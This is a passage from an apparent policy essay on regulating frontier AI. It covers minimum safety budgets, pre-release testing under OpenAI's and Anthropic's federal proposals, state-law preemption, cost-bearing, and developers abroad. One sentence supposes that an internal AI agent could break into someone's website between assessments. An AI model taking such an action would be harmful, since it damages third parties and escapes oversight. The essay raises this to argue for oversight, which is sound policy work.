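Another proposal is to require developers to spend a minimum share of their research budget on safety. With a 20% minimum, a developer with an annual research budget of $10 billion would have to spend $2 billion a year on safety research. The rule is simple, and the regulator would not need to know which research will work. It would also protect a company's safety teams when executives want to use the teams' computing power for the next product.

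The obvious way to evade a safety spending rule is to relabel other spending as safety, but racing may be a more serious problem. In Gan's model, developers respond to a higher safety share by racing harder, which cancels much of the benefit. A spending rule would therefore probably work much better combined with a limit on the pace of development than as a substitute for one.

### Testing before release

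On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law, the proposal Khan reviews. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

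Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice in practice. The deadline makes this worse, since the rule is weakest when the evaluators are overloaded. An earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, which is about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. Khan would replace automatic permission with a limited extension, and she thinks the rest of the scheme is mostly workable. But neither publishing a warning nor paying damages afterwards would undo the harm from a catastrophe.

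As Khan accepts, OpenAI's design has a reasonable motive, because it keeps a single government office from deciding what the public may use. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a different one, modelled on aircraft testing, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

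A test before release would also come too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's blueprint covers internal models through periodic outside assessments, so an agent could break into someone's website between assessments. The House bill goes further, because its emergency orders and reporting duties apply to internal use.

All the federal proposals would override state laws on the same risks, at least for a time. A single national rule would spare developers from meeting several sets of requirements, but Khan warns that Congress could switch off working state laws years before CAISI has the methods and staff to replace them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June House draft the best federal framework so far but still judges it harmful on balance as written, because it overrides too much state law. Congress could avoid the gap Khan describes by letting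 state laws lapse only once the federal evaluations have started.

### Who would pay

Households in a capacity market cannot avoid paying for spare plants by switching supplier, because every supplier on the grid has to pay for them. But if an AI developer has to charge more because it keeps a larger safety margin, its customers can move to a developer with a smaller one.

A rule that covers every developer selling in a market solves part of this problem, because all of them face similar costs and prices can rise together. It works best for costs such as testing staff and security. It works less well for delay unless it also delays a developer's rivals, because charging customers more can't restore a lost lead.

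So far, governments have mainly found ways to fund enforcement. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, and Christoph would fund audits from permit auctions. A chip tax would reach every developer that buys taxed chips, whoever its customers are, and would slightly slow development. But raising even 1% of American GDP would mean collecting $290 billion a year.

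### Developers beyond the border

A government can apply its rules to foreign developers that want to sell in its market. The EU does this to American companies, and the threat of losing European customers gives even a small AI Office some influence. The office has much less influence over a developer that does not need those customers. It can also do little about models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot observe what users do with them or recall them. Khan notes that the incident reports in OpenAI's blueprint would miss such models for this reason.

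Governments also face the free-rider problem that retail suppliers face with operating reserves. A country with 1% of the world's population that funds safety research or restrains its own developers bears the whole cost but gets roughly 1% of the lives saved. Larger countries have more reason to act alone, but one country's restraint, like one company's in Gan's model, accomplishes less if developers elsewhere keep going.

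The usual answer is an international agreement, and the electricity industry has a modest example of one. The 2003 blackout spread from Ohio to Toronto, and NERC's standards now cover the United States and much of Canada. That cooperation only had to include companies connected to the grid, because only they could bring it down, and a utility had to be connected to do business. But an AI developer in a country outside an agreement could still cause a disaster in the countries that joined.
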